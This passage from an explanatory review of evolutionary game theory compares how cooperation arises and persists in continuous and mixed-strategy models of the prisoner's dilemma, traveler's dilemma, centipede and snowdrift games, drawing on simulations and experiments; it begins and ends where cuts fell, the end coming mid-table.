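*Effects of neighbourhood size and connectivity on the spatial Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma* (Ifti, Killingback and Doebeli, 2004) comes closer to testing whether cooperation can emerge, because its lattice model includes mutation and can start with almost no cooperation. Each player chooses an investment I, which lowers its own payoff by 0.7 × I and raises each partner's payoff by 8 × (1 − e⁻ᴵ). Unlike in the donation game, the benefit levels off as investment grows. Players copy their most successful neighbour.

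On a grid of 4,900 players with eight neighbours each, investments started at no more than 0.0001 and rose to an average of about 1.05, so the starting levels don't explain this cooperation. The group's payoff would be highest if everyone invested about 2.4, but at 1.05 players already earn 80% of that maximum. Changing the mutation rate from 0.5% to 5% affected how fast investment rose and how much it fluctuated, but not its long-run average.

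It depends on players having few neighbours. Ifti and colleagues enlarged the neighbourhood in which players both interact and look for someone to copy.

| Neighbours per player | Average investment |
|---|---|
| 8 | 1.05 |
| 24 | about the same |
| 48 | 0.85 |
| 80 | 0.6 |
| 120 | 0.04 |

With 120 neighbours, investment was close to zero, as in a well-mixed population. The limit did not depend on the size of the grid, as long as the grid was reasonably large. On a grid of only 900 players with 80 neighbours each, chance fluctuations were so large that investment, and with it cooperation, often fell to zero.

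In networks built to resemble social networks, where a player's acquaintances tend to know one another, cooperation survived up to an average of about 150 neighbours, compared with about 20 in random networks. Ifti and colleagues take this as strong evidence that such clustering sustains cooperation. Their model has no discrete version for comparison, so it cannot show how much letting investments vary continuously helps cooperation survive.

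### Adding players who never change

Si and colleagues studied populations in which some players are bots that never change their strategy, though the other players can copy them. In most of the simulations, the bots' level of cooperation was 0.9, and they made up at most half the population. The reported cooperation excludes the bots.

In a well-mixed population of 500 with β = 10, cooperative bots increased cooperation under all three kinds of strategy. When half the players were bots, cooperation stayed dominant up to about r = 0.1 under continuous and mixed strategies. Under discrete strategies, it declined at much lower values of r.

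A short calculation for continuous strategies explains the limit. Suppose half the players are bots at 0.9, the ordinary players are also at 0.9, and a few ordinary players switch to full defection. Let F be the probability that a player at 0.9 copies a defector it meets. Defectors gain members from the ordinary players at a rate proportional to F and lose members to the ordinary players and to the bots, each at a rate proportional to 1 − F. Defection therefore spreads only if F is greater than 2(1 − F), which means F must be above two thirds. If payoffs are averages per partner, this happens once r exceeds about 0.075. Below that, all ordinary players can end up at the bots' level.

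Discrete strategies do worse largely because of how the study defines the bots. With discrete strategies, a bot level of 0.9 means that 90% of the bots always cooperate and 10% always defect, so ordinary players have permanent defectors to copy. By the same reasoning, cooperation should be 71% at r = 0.05 and 40% at r = 0.1. If all the discrete bots cooperated, defection would spread only above r = 0.067, almost the same limit as for continuous strategies.

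The calculation works only with averaged payoffs, although Si and colleagues describe payoffs as accumulated. If payoffs were summed over 499 partners, the defectors' lead would be so large that F would be practically 1 and the bots would have no effect at β = 10. The random outcomes at r = 0 in the earlier simulations also suggest averaging, because a full defector's summed payoff would still be 1 higher than a full cooperator's. Averaging makes imitation in the well-mixed populations much weaker than β = 10 suggests.

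The bots stopped sustaining cooperation when imitation became strong enough. At r = 0.1 this happened near β = 100, and ordinary players then defected whichever of the three kinds of strategy they used. Under weaker imitation, the bots also made outcomes more predictable by keeping the population from drifting. They act like a steady stream of mutations towards 0.9 that selection cannot stop. Cooperation persists in these populations because of the bots, not because cooperating is advantageous.

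On a lattice of 100,000 players, the results for the three kinds of strategy diverged from about β = 1 upwards. With weaker imitation, bots increased cooperation in every case. At β = 10, they had opposite effects:

| Kind of strategy | Without bots | Effect of adding cooperative bots |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete or continuous | Cooperation survives up to about r = 0.13 | Less cooperation below r = 0.13, and at most 10% above it |
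| Mixed | Outcomes vary between runs | More cooperation at every r tested, up to 0.2 |

With discrete and continuous strategies, cooperative bots help neighbouring defectors, who then earn more than anyone else. Cooperators copy the defectors, and the clusters of cooperators break up. With mixed strategies, a bot that cooperates with probability 0.9 defects a tenth of the time, and when it does so among helpful neighbours, it can earn more than a full defector nearby.

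In an example from Si and colleagues, a player with a cooperation level of 0.4 has a bot and a full defector among its neighbours. The bot has just defected and received help from three neighbours, for a payoff of 3(1 + r). The defector has four bots among its own neighbours. If two of them help, the defector earns 2(1 + r), and the player copies the bot. If all four help, the defector earns 4(1 + r), and the player copies the defector. A player that copies the bot adopts its level of 0.9, so cooperation spreads even though the bot happened to defect in that round. Over time the ordinary players split into two groups, one at the bots' level and one at full defection.

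A bot that never defects cannot get ahead in this way, which also explains why perfectly cooperative bots were not the most effective with mixed strategies. Ordinary players cooperated most when the bots sometimes defected, even at r = 0.2, where a lattice alone did not sustain cooperation.

### A laboratory comparison

People may respond to a wider choice differently from simulated players. Heuer and Orland (2019), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested this with 97 students at the University of Potsdam. Each student played a one-shot game with ten anonymous partners and made one decision that applied to all ten. The payoffs, in euro cents, were as follows.

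| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Student cooperates | 75 | 25 |
| Student defects | 85 | 30 |

The 48 students in the "pure" group had to cooperate with all ten partners or with none. The 49 in the "mixed" group chose how many times out of ten to cooperate, and a computer put their choices in random order. Before deciding, everyone estimated how much the others would cooperate. The students got no information about anyone else's decisions.

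Cooperation was lower in the mixed group (60%) than in the pure group (75%; p = 0.0003). Heuer and Orland had predicted the opposite. They reasoned that people who want to cooperate but fear exploitation would defect if they had to choose between cooperating and defecting, but with a mixture could match the cooperation they expected from others.

Students in the mixed group also expected less cooperation from others, 59% compared with 66%. Adjusting for these expectations reduced the gap in cooperation from 15 to 12 percentage points and weakened the evidence for it (p = 0.098). After also adjusting for how many other participants each student knew, the gap was 11 points and no longer statistically significant. But the choices on offer may have influenced students' expectations, in which case adjusting for them removes part of the effect.

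Most students in the mixed group chose intermediate levels, and their choices followed their expectations more closely than in the pure group, with a correlation of 0.40 compared with 0.14. A reviewer of the paper suggested an explanation for the mixed group's lower average cooperation. If everyone is inclined to cooperate 60% of the time, they will do so when they can choose any level, but round up to full cooperation when they must choose all or nothing. Heuer and Orland note that testing this would require the same people to make both kinds of decision. They also expect that the effect could reverse in a harsher game, where people who would otherwise defect completely might cooperate a little.

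The experiment shows which levels people choose at the start, but not which levels spread, because nobody saw another player's payoff, imitated anyone or played again. The mixed choice was also a fixed quota rather than a probability, so a student who chose six cooperated exactly six times. The starting levels matter a great deal in models without mutation, and the students' choices differ from the even spread from 0 to 1 that the Kyushu group assumed. A laboratory test of the evolutionary claim would have to let participants see one another's payoffs and revise their choices over many rounds, in groups of different sizes. Some groups would receive expected payoffs and others the payoffs from randomly drawn actions.

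## Why do games with many possible choices leave more room for cooperation?

In the donation game, a continuum of cooperation levels slows the loss of cooperation, but less cooperative levels are always more common than more cooperative ones. The traveler's dilemma and the centipede game also have many choices, and in both the only equilibrium outcome is the least cooperative. Yet in models of finite populations, selection can favour cooperation in these games, and people often cooperate in experiments. The number of choices cannot be the whole reason, since the donation game can have infinitely many. The difference is that in these two games a large step towards cooperation can lower a player's payoff no more than a small step does.

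### The traveler's dilemma

In a game the economist Kaushik Basu published in 1994, an airline loses identical souvenirs belonging to two travelers, and a manager asks each of them separately to claim a sum between R and M. If the claims are equal, both travelers receive that amount. If they differ, the lower claimant receives the lower claim plus R, as a reward for apparent honesty, and the higher claimant receives the lower claim minus R. Basu used whole-number claims from 2 to 100 and R = 2.

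| Traveler's claim | Partner claims 2 | Partner claims 99 | Partner claims 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 99 | 0 | 99 | 101 |
| 100 | 0 | 97 | 100 |

Two claims of 100 give the pair the highest total, but a traveler who expects the other to claim 100 does better with 99. The other can foresee this and claim 98, and so on. Against any claim n above the minimum, claiming n − 1 earns R − 1 more than matching it. So if R is above 1, two equal claims above the minimum are never an equilibrium. Unequal claims aren't either, because the higher claimant gains R by matching the lower one. When both claim the minimum, R, neither can go lower, and a traveler who claimed more would earn 0 instead of R, so this is the only Nash equilibrium.

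*An Application of Evolutionary Game Theory to Social Dilemmas* (Iyer, Reyes and Killingback, 2014) gives the example of the greater ani, a bird whose females sometimes share a nest. Each female throws out eggs until she starts laying her own. If both start early, both can lay many eggs, but a female who waits a little longer can destroy the other's eggs.

People don't reliably play the equilibrium. In an experiment that Iyer and colleagues use as a benchmark, 50 participants could claim between 180 and 300. The equilibrium claim is 180 both when R is 5 and when R is 180. When R was 5, roughly 80% claimed the maximum and the average claim was 280. When R was 180, close to 80% claimed the minimum and the average was 201.

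### Small steps down and long jumps up

Suppose that a population contains only two claims, d units apart, and that j of the N players make the higher one. Compared with receiving the lower claim every time, a high claimant gains d from each of the j − 1 other high claimants and loses R to each of the N − j low claimants. A low claimant gains R from each of the j high claimants. The high claimants' average lead is therefore

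[(j − 1)d − NR]/(N − 1)

In a large population, players making the higher claim earn more once their share exceeds R/d. For claims of 100 and 2, that is about 2%. For claims of 100 and 99, R/d is 2, and a share cannot exceed 1, so the lower claim always earns more.

The higher of two claims risk-dominates the lower if it earns more when half the population makes each claim, which requires the difference between them, d, to exceed 2R. The highest and lowest claims differ by M − R, so the highest risk-dominates the lowest if M > 3R. A claim one unit below the highest risk-dominates the highest if R exceeds one half. Basu's game meets both conditions. Of the 98 claims above 2, 94 risk-dominate 2, whereas only 97, 98 and 99 risk-dominate 100.

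Ramírez, Smerlak and colleagues (2022), in *Diversity enables the jump towards cooperation for the Traveler's Dilemma*, describe the Traveler's Dilemma as a local game inside a global one. Claims less than R apart form a prisoner's dilemma, while claims further apart form a coordination game. They call repeated undercutting the "stairway to hell".

The formula for the lead also gives the chance that a mutant takes over. The figures below are for Basu's game with 100 players, Fermi imitation and averaged payoffs. A neutral mutant would have a 1% chance of taking over.

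| Everyone else claims | Mutant claims | Chance of takeover, β = 0.1 | Chance of takeover, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 10.5% | 65% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.000003% | practically zero |
| 2 | 12 | 0.5% | practically zero |
| 2 | 22 | 2.0% | 0.0003% |
| 2 | 100 | 11% | 1.6% |

Once everyone in a population claims 2, claims can hardly ever climb back one unit at a time, but a single mutant claiming 100 is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant, even at β = 1. Claims therefore fall and stay low when mutants' claims differ only slightly from their parents', but they can jump back up from almost any level when mutants can make any claim.

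The pattern is reversed in the donation game, where a mutant that cooperates slightly is almost neutral among full defectors and a full cooperator has practically no chance of spreading. Each extra unit of cooperation reduces the cooperator's payoff by the same amount, and defectors receive as much of the help as other cooperators do. In the traveler's dilemma, a player who claims 100 when the partner claims 2 loses no more than one who claims 3, because both receive 0. Players gain a lot only if both claim high, because a low claimant never receives more than its own claim plus R.

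### How often the high claims win

Manapat, Rand and colleagues used these features to explain human behaviour in *Stochastic evolutionary dynamics resolve the Traveler's Dilemma* (2012). They modelled finite populations with varying selection intensities and mutation rates, and proved that weak selection can favour high claims. More generally, selection favoured high claims when R was small relative to M and low claims when R was large.

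A formula that Tarnita and colleagues derived for continuous strategies can be used to calculate when selection should favour high claims. If mutations are rare, selection is weak and mutants are equally likely to make any claim, the formula ranks claims by their average advantage over all the others. The higher of two claims has an advantage of d − 2R, where d is the difference between the claims and R is both the bonus for the lower claim and the penalty for the higher one. The highest claim is on average half the range above the others, so selection favours it if the range is more than 4R. In the experiment with claims from 180 to 300, the range is 120, which is 24 times R when R = 5 and two thirds of R when R = 180. The calculation therefore predicts high claims when R = 5 and low claims when R = 180, as observed.

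If mutations are very frequent, players' claims spread almost evenly over the range. The best reply to an even spread is close to M − 2R, which is 96 in Basu's game. A claim of 100 loses too often to claims just below it, while a claim of 50 gives up too much against the half of the population that claims more.

Stronger selection works against high claims when mutations are rare. In a population of 100 where everyone else claims 2, players who claim 100 earn less than the others until there are four of them. At β = 0.1, these mutants can easily reach that number by chance. At β = 10 they practically never do, whereas a mutant who undercuts the others by one unit almost always takes over.

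Manapat and colleagues adjusted the selection intensity and mutation rate in their model and closely reproduced the claims people made in a traveler's dilemma experiment. Selection can favour high claims in this model, whereas partial cooperation in the donation game only persists. High claims aren't stable, however, because players who claim 99 can invade a population that claims 100.

### The centipede game

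In the centipede game, two players take turns. On each turn, a player either takes the larger share of a growing sum, which ends the game, or passes. The version in *Tutorial* (Saponara, 2024) has up to four decisions, and the sum doubles with every pass.

| When someone takes | Player 1 receives | Player 2 receives |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1's first turn | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Player 2's first turn | 0.2 | 0.8 |
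| Player 1's second turn | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Player 2's second turn | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Never | 6.4 | 1.6 |

On the last turn, player 2 should take, because taking earns 3.2 and passing earns 1.6. Player 1 can foresee this and should take one turn earlier, earning 1.6 instead of 0.8. Repeating this reasoning for each earlier turn, known as backward induction, leads to player 1 taking 0.4 on the first turn and leaving 0.1 for player 2. In experiments, however, people rarely take on the first turn.

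*Evolutionary dynamics in finite populations can explain the full range of cooperative behaviors* (Rand and Nowak, 2012) attributes the greater room for cooperation to risk dominance. If each player has each role half the time, the payoffs in the table give two players who always pass an average of 4 each, and two who always take at once an average of 0.25. When the two types meet, the passer averages 0.15 and the taker 0.6. Passing therefore risk-dominates taking by a wide margin, and passers earn more than takers once they make up 3% of a large population. Against someone who takes at once, passing every time earns no less than passing once and then taking.

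Nearby strategies again form a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose one player always passes and another passes every time except on player 2's final turn. The second player averages 4.8 against the first, who averages only 1.2. Two players who always pass average 4 each, and two who stop on player 2's final turn average 2 each. Selection therefore lowers cooperation in small steps, and mutants can restore it with a large jump, as in the traveler's dilemma.

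Rand and Nowak found that selection in a finite population can favour both delayed taking and full cooperation. Their model reproduced behaviour from two experiments after they fitted a single number, the population size multiplied by the selection intensity (β). Saponara repeated the analysis and got a match when this product was about 30, for example with 1,000 players and β = 0.03. Weaker selection led to more cooperation.

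Under Fermi imitation, with Saponara's example values and the payoffs above, a single player who always passes has about six times the neutral chance of taking over a population of players who take immediately. A single player who takes only on the final turn has about 24 times the neutral chance of taking over a population of players who always pass. Both takeovers are therefore common enough for the population to keep changing.

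The population size cannot be inferred from the fitted product of population size and selection intensity (β), because the odds of a takeover depend almost entirely on that product. With rare mutations, 100 players at β = 0.3 produce nearly the same long-run mix as 1,000 players at β = 0.03. If the population grows and β stays the same, the product rises and long jumps become much rarer. In a population of a million at β = 0.03, passing would have practically no chance of spreading from a single player to the 3% at which it becomes advantageous. Testing whether people's behaviour depends on group size in this way would require an experiment that varies group size.

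### Mistakes about who claimed less

Iyer and colleagues explain high claims in the traveler's dilemma without long jumps. Claims in their model run continuously from 0 to 1, and errors sometimes reverse which player counts as the lower claimant. A player with claim x counts as lower than a partner with claim y with probability

1/(1 + exp(−k(y − x)))

where a larger k means fewer errors. If the claims are equal, the probability is one half.

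If everyone makes the same claim and one player raises it by a tiny amount ε, half the time this player counts as the lower claimant and receives ε more. But the increase also makes the player more likely, by kε/4, to count as the higher claimant instead of the lower, which reduces the payoff by 2R. The expected gain, ε/2, exceeds the expected loss, kεR/2, if R < 1/k. Claims then rise to the maximum, but if R is larger they fall to the minimum.

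Iyer and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of 1,000 players over 20,000 generations, with a 5% mutation rate and tiny mutations (standard deviation 0.005). With k = 2, claims ended high at R = 0.15 and low at R = 0.85. The network on which players interacted made very little difference. When the researchers removed the errors and restored the original payoffs, claims stayed low at every R, as expected when mutations are too small for a jump.

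However, the errors also change the equilibrium. At k = 2 and R = 0.15, a player whose partner claims 1 does best by also claiming 1, and two claims of 0 are no longer an equilibrium. Game theory would therefore predict high claims in this model once the payoffs include the errors, so these claims don't show that cooperation can survive when the least cooperative choice is the equilibrium.

The errors are also large. At k = 2, a player who claims the maximum counts as the lower claimant 12% of the time when the other player claims the minimum. Smaller errors could still account for the experiment described above. When claims are rescaled to a range of 1, the experiment's two values of R are 0.042 and 1.5, so any k between 0.67 and 24 predicts high claims in the first case and low claims in the second.

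### High claims without chance

When mutations are rare, a high claimant among low ones needs luck to get past the early stage. Luck becomes unnecessary if mutations are common enough to supply other high claimants constantly. Ramírez and colleagues show this with an infinite population in which mutants are equally likely to adopt any other claim. Without mutation, the population fell to the lowest claim. With a mutation probability of 70% and R = 2, many claims coexisted and 96 was the most common. A claim of 96 is the best reply to the nearly even spread of claims that such frequent mutation produces.

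Much less mutation would be enough to make the lowest claim less profitable than a high one. If all players claim 2 except for mutants spread evenly over the range, a claim of 96 earns more than a claim of 2 once mutants exceed about 4% of the population. Undercutting would then start again from the top, so we can't infer from this figure where claims would settle.

Ramírez and colleagues also simulated a finite population of 100 players with R = 2 for 1,000 generations, varying how often mutations occurred and how much they could change a claim. Claims became high only when mutations were both frequent and large. Low claims were more common under strong selection, because small payoff differences quickly removed the variety that mutation had introduced. When selection was very weak, chance had more influence than payoffs on which claims spread.

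In their model of introspection, each of two players repeatedly compares their current claim with a random alternative, holding the other's claim fixed. The effect of selection intensity reversed in this model, with strong selection leading to high claims. If the players are at 50 and 49, the player at 50 receives 47 and would also receive 47 at 90, so that player loses nothing by moving to 90. The player at 49 then gains from almost any higher claim. In the prisoner's dilemma under the same rule, both players learn to defect when selection is strong, because a player who cooperates more always lowers their own payoff.

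Ramírez and colleagues' general explanation for high claims is "diversity", meaning the presence of suboptimal strategies. They apply it to mutation in populations, random alternatives in introspection, and an earlier model by Goeree and Holt in which people learn with errors. These processes are quite different, and variety alone doesn't make selection favour cooperation. Mutation also creates plenty of variety in the donation game, but average cooperation there stays below one half. Ramírez and colleagues add that diversity helps only if the structure of the game allows it.

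Berkemer, Starke and Kawamoto (2023), in *Sampling dynamics applied to the traveler's dilemma reveals non-Nash behavior*, obtain high claims in a model without mutation or a finite population. Their players learn from experience instead of imitation. Each player tries every claim against randomly chosen opponents and adopts the one that earned the most. Berkemer and colleagues prove that, with enough possible claims, almost every starting point leads to an equilibrium in which several claims survive.

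A player with more claims to try has more chances to meet a cooperative partner. Suppose that 1% of a large population claims 100, everyone else claims 2, and a player tries each of the 99 possible claims once. The player has a 63% chance of meeting a partner who claims 100 in at least one of the 98 trials above 2. Such a trial earns at least 5, while the trial of 2 earns at most 4, so the player adopts a higher claim. The low claims of the other 99% therefore don't last. Berkemer points out in *Disputable advantage of experience in the travelers' dilemma* that players may do better with smaller samples, even if gathering experience costs nothing.

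Learning of this kind can also preserve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich (2021) studied players who test cooperation and defection k times each, with a new partner every time. Defection took over when k = 1, but when k was larger and the gain from defecting was not too great, the population settled at 28% to 50% cooperation from any starting mix of cooperation and defection.

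In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, rare cooperators become more common if players test each action twice, but not if they test each once. Let x be the small share of cooperators. With one test of each action, cooperation looks better with probability x(1 − x), the same as a cooperator's chance of out-earning a defector after one encounter each. This is less than x, so cooperation declines. With two tests of each, a player who meets one cooperator and one defector while cooperating earns 2 − 1 = 1, which beats the 0 earned by defecting against two defectors. The chance of this is about 2x, which is more than x, so cooperation spreads. Cooperation can therefore survive without a wide choice of actions, even in an infinite population, if players learn from small samples. An earlier version of the paper, *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff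 Dynamics* (2020), cites a similar result by Sandholm and colleagues for the centipede game, where cooperation survived even when players tested each action many times.

### Does a good fit identify the mechanism?

All these explanations can account for high claims when R is small. Several also predict that claims fall as R rises, as does the lattice model in *Evolution of cooperation in spatial traveler's dilemma game* (2012). Observing that fall is therefore weak evidence for any one of them. The "optimin" criterion in *Super-Nash Performance* (2019) predicts it too, without learning or evolution. A player using this criterion judges each outcome by the lowest payoff they could be left with after the partner makes a profitable switch, and aims for the outcome where that payoff is highest.

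The value of R at which claims fall is more informative. With claims from 180 to 300, the calculation for rare mutations and weak selection predicts a fall at R = 30. The optimin criterion predicts one near R = 60, because a partner tempted away from 300 would leave the other player with at least 301 − 2R, which has to exceed the guaranteed 180. In Iyer and colleagues' model, the fall can occur almost anywhere, depending on k. An experiment with R = 45 would separate the first two predictions, which experiments with R = 5 and R = 180 cannot do.

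A theory may also fit what people do because it rules out very little. *Satisficing Equilibrium* (2024) lets players settle for any of their k best replies. With k = 2 and R = 2, every pair of equal claims is an equilibrium, 50 and 50 as well as 100 and 100. The paper acknowledges that predicting which equilibrium people choose would require a further theory.

The evolutionary models have few parameters, and Rand and Nowak's single number has to match whole distributions of behaviour, so their fit is more impressive than a correct prediction of the direction. But that number is estimated from the behaviour the model is meant to explain. Nobody measured how many people the participants had imitated in the past, or how strongly they had responded to payoffs. Participants cannot imitate anyone during a one-shot experiment, so the models also require that people bring habits formed by earlier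 imitation into the laboratory.

Some of the randomness captured by a fitted parameter may be confusion. In an experiment on instructions in *Three Essays in Behavioural and Experimental Economics* (2022), participants made a one-shot decision without a partner. Many failed to choose the option that paid the most, and presenting the instructions better removed about half of these failures. A model that treats mistakes as mutation or weak selection would therefore need different parameters for the same game when the instructions improve.

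Ispano and Schwardmann, in *Cooperating over losses and competing over gains*, varied whether participants in a traveler's dilemma stood to gain or lose money, and found substantially more cooperation over losses. Fermi imitation depends only on differences between payoffs, so a model that uses it predicts the same behavior when the same amount is subtracted from every payoff. To match both results, such a model would need a different selection intensity or mutation rate for losses, and nothing in the model explains why either should change.

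## When does selection itself prefer partial cooperation?

Selection makes partial cooperation the most common strategy in games where cooperating is the better reply to a defector and defecting is the better reply to a cooperator. The snowdrift game has this property, but no prisoner's dilemma does. Cooperation survives in the snowdrift game even in an infinite population, because universal defection is not an equilibrium there.

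### Four kinds of game

With rare mutations and weak selection, the density of cooperation level p increases with p where p(R − T) + (1 − p)(S − P) is positive and decreases where it is negative. The shape of the density therefore depends on whether S exceeds P and whether R exceeds T. The table sorts two-strategy games by these two comparisons, following the classification by Tarnita and colleagues.

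| Game | Better reply to a defector | Better reply to a cooperator | Most common level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defect | Defect | Full defection |
| Snowdrift, hawk–dove | Cooperate | Defect | A mixture |
| Stag hunt | Defect | Cooperate | One of the two extremes |
| Harmony | Cooperate | Cooperate | Full cooperation |

In the snowdrift row, the density rises from p = 0 and falls towards p = 1. It peaks at the mixture where both actions earn the same, which is

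p* = (S − P)/[(S − P) + (T − R)]

In the stag hunt the curve is inverted, so a mixed strategy can be the least common but never the most common.

More frequent mutation moves the peak. If u is the mutation probability, Tarnita and colleagues' result amounts to a peak at p* + (Nu/2)(p* − ½). They tested this on the hawk–dove game, in which two animals contest a prize. Hawks escalate and doves retreat, and when two hawks meet, one wins the prize and the other is injured. With payoffs of 2 for the prize and −5 for an injury, the equilibrium is to play hawk 40% of the time. In a population of ten with one mutation per generation, the formula puts the peak at 35%, and simulations agreed closely with the predicted curve. The peak is below 40% because mutants play hawk half the time on average, and playing dove more often earns more against them. The peak is also very flat under the weak selection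 used in these simulations. At δ = 0.02, the best strategy is only about 0.8% more common than it would be if payoffs made no difference.

With one mutation per generation, a mixture is the most common strategy only if p* lies between one sixth and five sixths. Outside that range, a pure strategy is the most common, and the same is true in almost every game when the mutation rate is very high.

### Two drivers and a snowdrift

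In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck on opposite sides of a snowdrift. Clearing the road benefits both, no matter who shovels. Martins and Vicente (2007) use a version in which the open road is worth 4 to each driver and clearing it has a total cost of 2, which the drivers share if both shovel.

| | Partner shovels | Partner stays in the car |
|---|---|---|
| Driver shovels | 3 | 2 |
| Driver stays in the car | 4 | 0 |

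Each driver would rather leave the work to the other. But if one waits, the other gets 2 by shovelling and 0 by waiting, so both waiting is not an equilibrium. The mixed equilibrium is at p* = 2/3. If the work cost 6 instead of 2, a lone shoveller would get −2, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

*Well-mixed populations* (Hauert, 2004) shows both outcomes in simulations of 10,000 players with small mutations. In the prisoner's dilemma, the average probability of cooperating started at 99% and fell until cooperation vanished. In the snowdrift game, it started at 1% and rose to the intermediate equilibrium.

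Population size also has opposite effects in the two games. The calculation that gave the density exp(−Kp) for the donation game works for snowdrift payoffs too. Instead of a curve that falls from zero, it gives part of a bell curve centred on

(2/3) × (N − 3)/(N − 2)

with a width that shrinks as N grows. The averages below are for β = 0.1, expected payoffs and very rare mutations.

| Population size | Snowdrift game | Donation game (b = 3, c = 1) |
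|---|---|---|
| 8 | 51% | 42% |
| 98 | 65% | 10% |
| 998 | 67% | 1% |

In the snowdrift game, selection sustains cooperation, rather than chance as in the donation game, and larger populations settle closer to a cooperation level of two thirds. The calculation is less realistic here than for the donation game, because a level above p* and a level below it can invade each other and may coexist for a very long time. Mutations would have to be extraordinarily rare for the population to be uniform between mutations.

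A mixture can be the most common strategy without selection favouring cooperation overall. If the work costs 3.5 instead of 2, the balance falls to 22% cooperation. Partial cooperation is still the best strategy, but average cooperation is below the neutral 50%.

### Can a mixed strategy be stable in a finite population?

Maynard Smith's definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy has two parts. A mutant must not earn more against a resident than residents earn against each other. If it earns the same, residents must earn more against the mutant than mutants earn against one another. The stability of a mixed equilibrium always depends on the second part, because every strategy earns the same against the equilibrium strategy.

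*Evolutionary stability for large populations* (Neill, 2004) reports that Riley in 1979 and Vickery in 1987 showed that mutants can invade a finite population whose strategy passes the test for evolutionary stability. A lone mutant has no other mutants to meet, so the second part of the test cannot count against it. Maynard Smith replied to Vickery in 1988, Vickery answered, and Schaffer proposed a separate definition for finite populations that same year.

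An example with five drivers is enough to show this. Suppose each driver plays every other driver and earns the expected payoff. At first they all shovel with probability 2/3, but then some switch to never shovelling. Call those who keep the original strategy residents and those who switch defectors. A resident earns 8/3 against another resident and 4/3 against a defector. A defector earns 8/3 against a resident and nothing against another defector.

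| Defectors among the five | Defector's average payoff | Resident's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.67 |

A single defector does better than the residents, two do equally well, and three would do worse. Neill derives a general formula for this break-even number that does not depend on population size. By his calculation, a population of 10,000 would also end up with two defectors, a negligible but nonzero share.

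A few surviving mutants can matter if another kind arrives later. In one of Neill's examples, two mutant strategies each survive in small numbers among the residents, and earn 1,000 whenever they meet each other. The residents survive either one alone but die out once both are present. Neill therefore proposes a test for large populations. It applies when a mutant earns as much against residents as residents earn against each other. The residents must then earn more against the mutant than it earns against them, and at least as much as mutants earn against each other. The first requirement is new. The second is weaker than Maynard Smith's, which does not allow equality. As a result, some strategies pass only Neill's test and others only Maynard Smith's. The 2/3 mixture fails Neill's test because residents earn 4/3 against a defector, who earns 8/3 against them.

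Neill leaves out random drift. A lone defector among 10,000 players has an advantage of only about 0.00013, which is far too small to keep one or two defectors from dying out by chance.

Schaffer's remedy was a slightly different mixture. For the drivers it is the centre of the bell curve above, (2/3)(N − 3)/(N − 2), or 44% in a population of five. Everyone then shovels less than at the textbook equilibrium, because shovelling also helps competitors, but the difference disappears as the population grows. Against this mixture, a lone mutant of any kind earns exactly as much as the residents, and two or more identical mutants earn less. So under weak selection, a mutant's chance of taking over is below 1/N.

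### A population of mixers or a mixture of types?

A population of pure types can also reach two-thirds cooperation if two thirds always shovel and one third never do. In the replicator equation, this population is equivalent to one in which everyone shovels with probability 2/3, and any combination of the two is at rest.

Taylor and colleagues report that Maynard Smith, in a 1988 paper, judged the mixed strategy more likely than a mixture of genetic types in a finite hawk–dove population. Martins and Vicente reach a similar conclusion by considering random disturbances. If a disturbance leaves too few shovellers, pure shovellers earn more than average and pure defectors earn less until the balance returns. If it leaves too many, the reverse happens. Mixed players earn more than average in both cases, so every disturbance slightly increases their share.

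The payoffs confirm this. If the overall level of cooperation is y, a player who shovels with probability 2/3 out-earns the population average by

3 × (y − 2/3)²

which is never negative. A disturbance of five percentage points gives the mixed players a lead of 0.0075, and one of ten points gives them 0.03. In Martins and Vicente's simulation, a single mixed player entered a balanced population of pure types, and the pure types eventually died out.

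Their formal derivation is less convincing than this argument. It keeps only the first-order effect of a disturbance, which averages out, and omits the squared term above. The expected share of pure types then stays constant, while the typical share falls because the noise weakens as pure types become rare. This would happen even if the mixed players had no advantage.

The noise in their model also comes from outside, through environmental changes that affect an effectively infinite population. Is the internal randomness of a population with a constant number of players enough? In the Moran process, drift moves the balance away from 2/3 and selection pulls it back, so that under weak selection the average squared deviation settles at about 1/(3wN). Putting this into the formula and multiplying by the selection intensity w gives the mixed players an expected growth advantage of

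w × 3 × 1/(3wN) = 1/N per generation

The payoffs and w have cancelled out. This advantage is just large enough to compete with drift. It roughly doubles a lone mixed player's chance of taking over, from 1/N to 2/N, if w is small and Nw is large. In a population of a million with w = 0.1, outside disturbances that typically shift the balance by five points would give an advantage about 750 times as large. The takeover by mixed players that Martins and Vicente found therefore depends mainly on shared environmental noise, and a constant population on its own gives it only weak support.

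When selection is stronger, other effects are just as large. Orzack and Hines (2005), in *The Evolution of Strategy Variation*, found that finite population size has effects both for and against a single mixed strategy. These effects are of the same order in the population size, so neither can be said to dominate. In their simulations, a population was generally much less likely to end with everyone playing the stable mixture than earlier work had reported. The outcome depended on the population size, the type of competition, and the number and distribution of strategies at the start. Bergstrom and Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Pure versus mixed strategists*, had compared pure and mixed strategists in a series of models, the last of which was a finite hawk–dove population, and concluded that selection distinguishes between them in subtle ways.

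None of these arguments shows an advantage for cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma. In them, mixed players gain only if disturbances keep pushing the population away from a balance between pure types, and the prisoner's dilemma has no such balance.

### Investments that can split a population

Cooperation can also be a matter of degree. In a continuous prisoner's dilemma, a player's investment benefits only the partner, so investing less always lowers the player's cost without reducing its own benefit. Selection therefore drives investment to zero in a well-mixed population, whatever the shapes of the benefit and cost functions.

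In the continuous snowdrift game, each player benefits from the pair's total investment, including their own. Doebeli, Hauert and Killingback showed in 2004 that a population can settle at an intermediate level of investment or split into high and low investors. An invented example with quadratic functions like theirs shows why. Suppose a total investment of t gives each player a benefit of 7t − 1.5t², so returns diminish, and everyone invests ½. The table compares two possible costs of investing x.

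| Cost of investing x | Mutant at 0 earns | Residents at ½ earn | Mutant at 1 earns |
|---|---|---|---|
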